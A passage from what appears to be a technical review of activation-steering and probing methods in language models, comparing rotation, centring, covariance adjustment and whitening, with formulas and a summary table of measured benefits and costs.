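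Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves less capacity for information other than the concept. The formula allows a more specific explanation. If $x$ starts perpendicular to $s$, rotation to $\gamma = 0.7$ at fixed length shrinks the original content to 71% of its size. The state's length does not affect the next block's computation, because that block receives only the direction. But each later block adds its own output to the stream, and the shrunken original content is smaller relative to those additions. A 20% longer state restores the content to 86%. A 40% longer one restores it completely and is what ordinary addition produces at the same angle. This may explain why addition matched to the same angle for every token also preserved fluency better than strict rotation.

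Length cannot be the whole explanation, though. Adding a vector and then rescaling to the original length gave similar results to ordinary addition, while rotating every state by the same angle, which also preserves length, gave much higher perplexity at large strengths. Adding a vector hardly turns a first-token state with a massive activation, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as far as any other state and may disrupt the attention sink. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference in perplexity more generally to how the change in angle varies between tokens. Leaving the first token unsteered would show how much of that difference comes from disrupting the sink.

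Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotation. In the four combinations of model and concept where rotation could reach the chosen level of side effect, the best directions for steering were again nearer the mean difference than the best directions for probing. An intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 73% for truthfulness in LLaMA, but the comparison is unfair because how far the method rotates a state depends on that state. With the intermediate directions in LLaMA and Qwen, the method intervened more on the test questions than on the neutral text used to set the side-effect limit.

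### Structure that a correction creates

A correction can produce a pattern that looks like a discovery about the model. Subtracting the mean across several concepts, for example, forces their vectors to sum to zero. If $k$ such vectors have equal length, the average cosine between them is

$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

Centring emotion vectors on their shared mean guarantees some opposition between them. The average cosine similarity between pairs is −0.14 for eight vectors of equal length. If there are two vectors, they are exact opposites whatever the emotions are.

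Whitening has a similar effect on claims that concepts are independent. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), whom Sadeghi and Becker cite for relating probing to steering, propose a causal inner product. It is meant to place concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word (English or French) and whether it refers to a man or a woman. In practice, they estimate it from the covariance $\Sigma_U$ of the token vectors in the output matrix:

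$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \Sigma_U^{-1} v$$

This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening with $\Sigma_U$. Cosines depend on an otherwise arbitrary choice of coordinates. Whitening makes that choice in a principled way, because the output matrix determines how a hidden state affects the next token.

Unrelated directions in a whitened high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. With $d$ equally important dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If nearly all the variance lay in ten dimensions before whitening, the standard deviation would have been about 0.32. Finding that two concepts are almost perpendicular after whitening is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as independent. A high cosine between related concepts is more informative, because it rarely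 occurs by chance.

With a small sample, whitening can remove all information about similarity. Let the rows of $X$ be the centred hidden states of $n$ texts, with fewer texts than coordinates, and write $X = USV^\top$. Whitening with the sample's own covariance replaces $X$ with a multiple of $U$. If the centred states have the maximum possible rank of $n-1$, then

$$UU^\top = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

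and every pair of texts has a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$. For 100 texts, the value is −0.01 for two paraphrases and for two unrelated sentences alike. Estimating the covariance from a much larger collection avoids this extreme, and adding a constant to every variance softens it.

Raw cosines also need a baseline. Sadeghi and Becker compared transferred steering vectors with vectors from shuffled labels, which contain no concept. The 95th percentile of the shuffled-label cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the model pair and the concept. A raw cosine of 0.6 can therefore arise by chance, whereas random directions in 4,096 dimensions would rarely have a whitened cosine as high as 0.1.

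### Measured benefits and costs

The table lists the main results for each correction. The results come from different models and tests, so comparing them does not show which correction works best.

| Correction | Use | Measured benefit | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Steering vector from one target dataset | Accuracy on six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7% in GPT-J-6B | Adds differences between the target data and general text; does nothing for an existing difference of means |
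| Removing components of neutral text | Emotion vectors | Less fluctuation between tokens; stronger sentiment steering in small Qwen models | May remove part of the concept; no consistent gain in sentiment detection |
| Strong covariance adjustment | Probe | AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference | Kept only 21–64% of the steering effect for truthfulness in the main experiment |
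| Mild covariance adjustment | Steering vector | 27–56% more effect for sentiment | Most of the gain disappears when the texts match |
| Choosing the sign from later heads | Steering attention heads | Better results in 27 of 30 experiments | Needs extra runs of the model; failed in three Qwen experiments |
| Rotation at fixed length | Applying a steering vector | Precise control of the angle; strong concept scores at moderate strength | Large loss of fluency at high strength |
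| Rotation with a 20% longer state | Applying a steering vector | Perplexity about 1.8 times lower than at fixed length | The best length has to be found for each model and task |
| Whitening | Comparing concept directions | Limits the influence of high-variance directions | Makes unrelated directions nearly perpendicular; unreliable with few texts |
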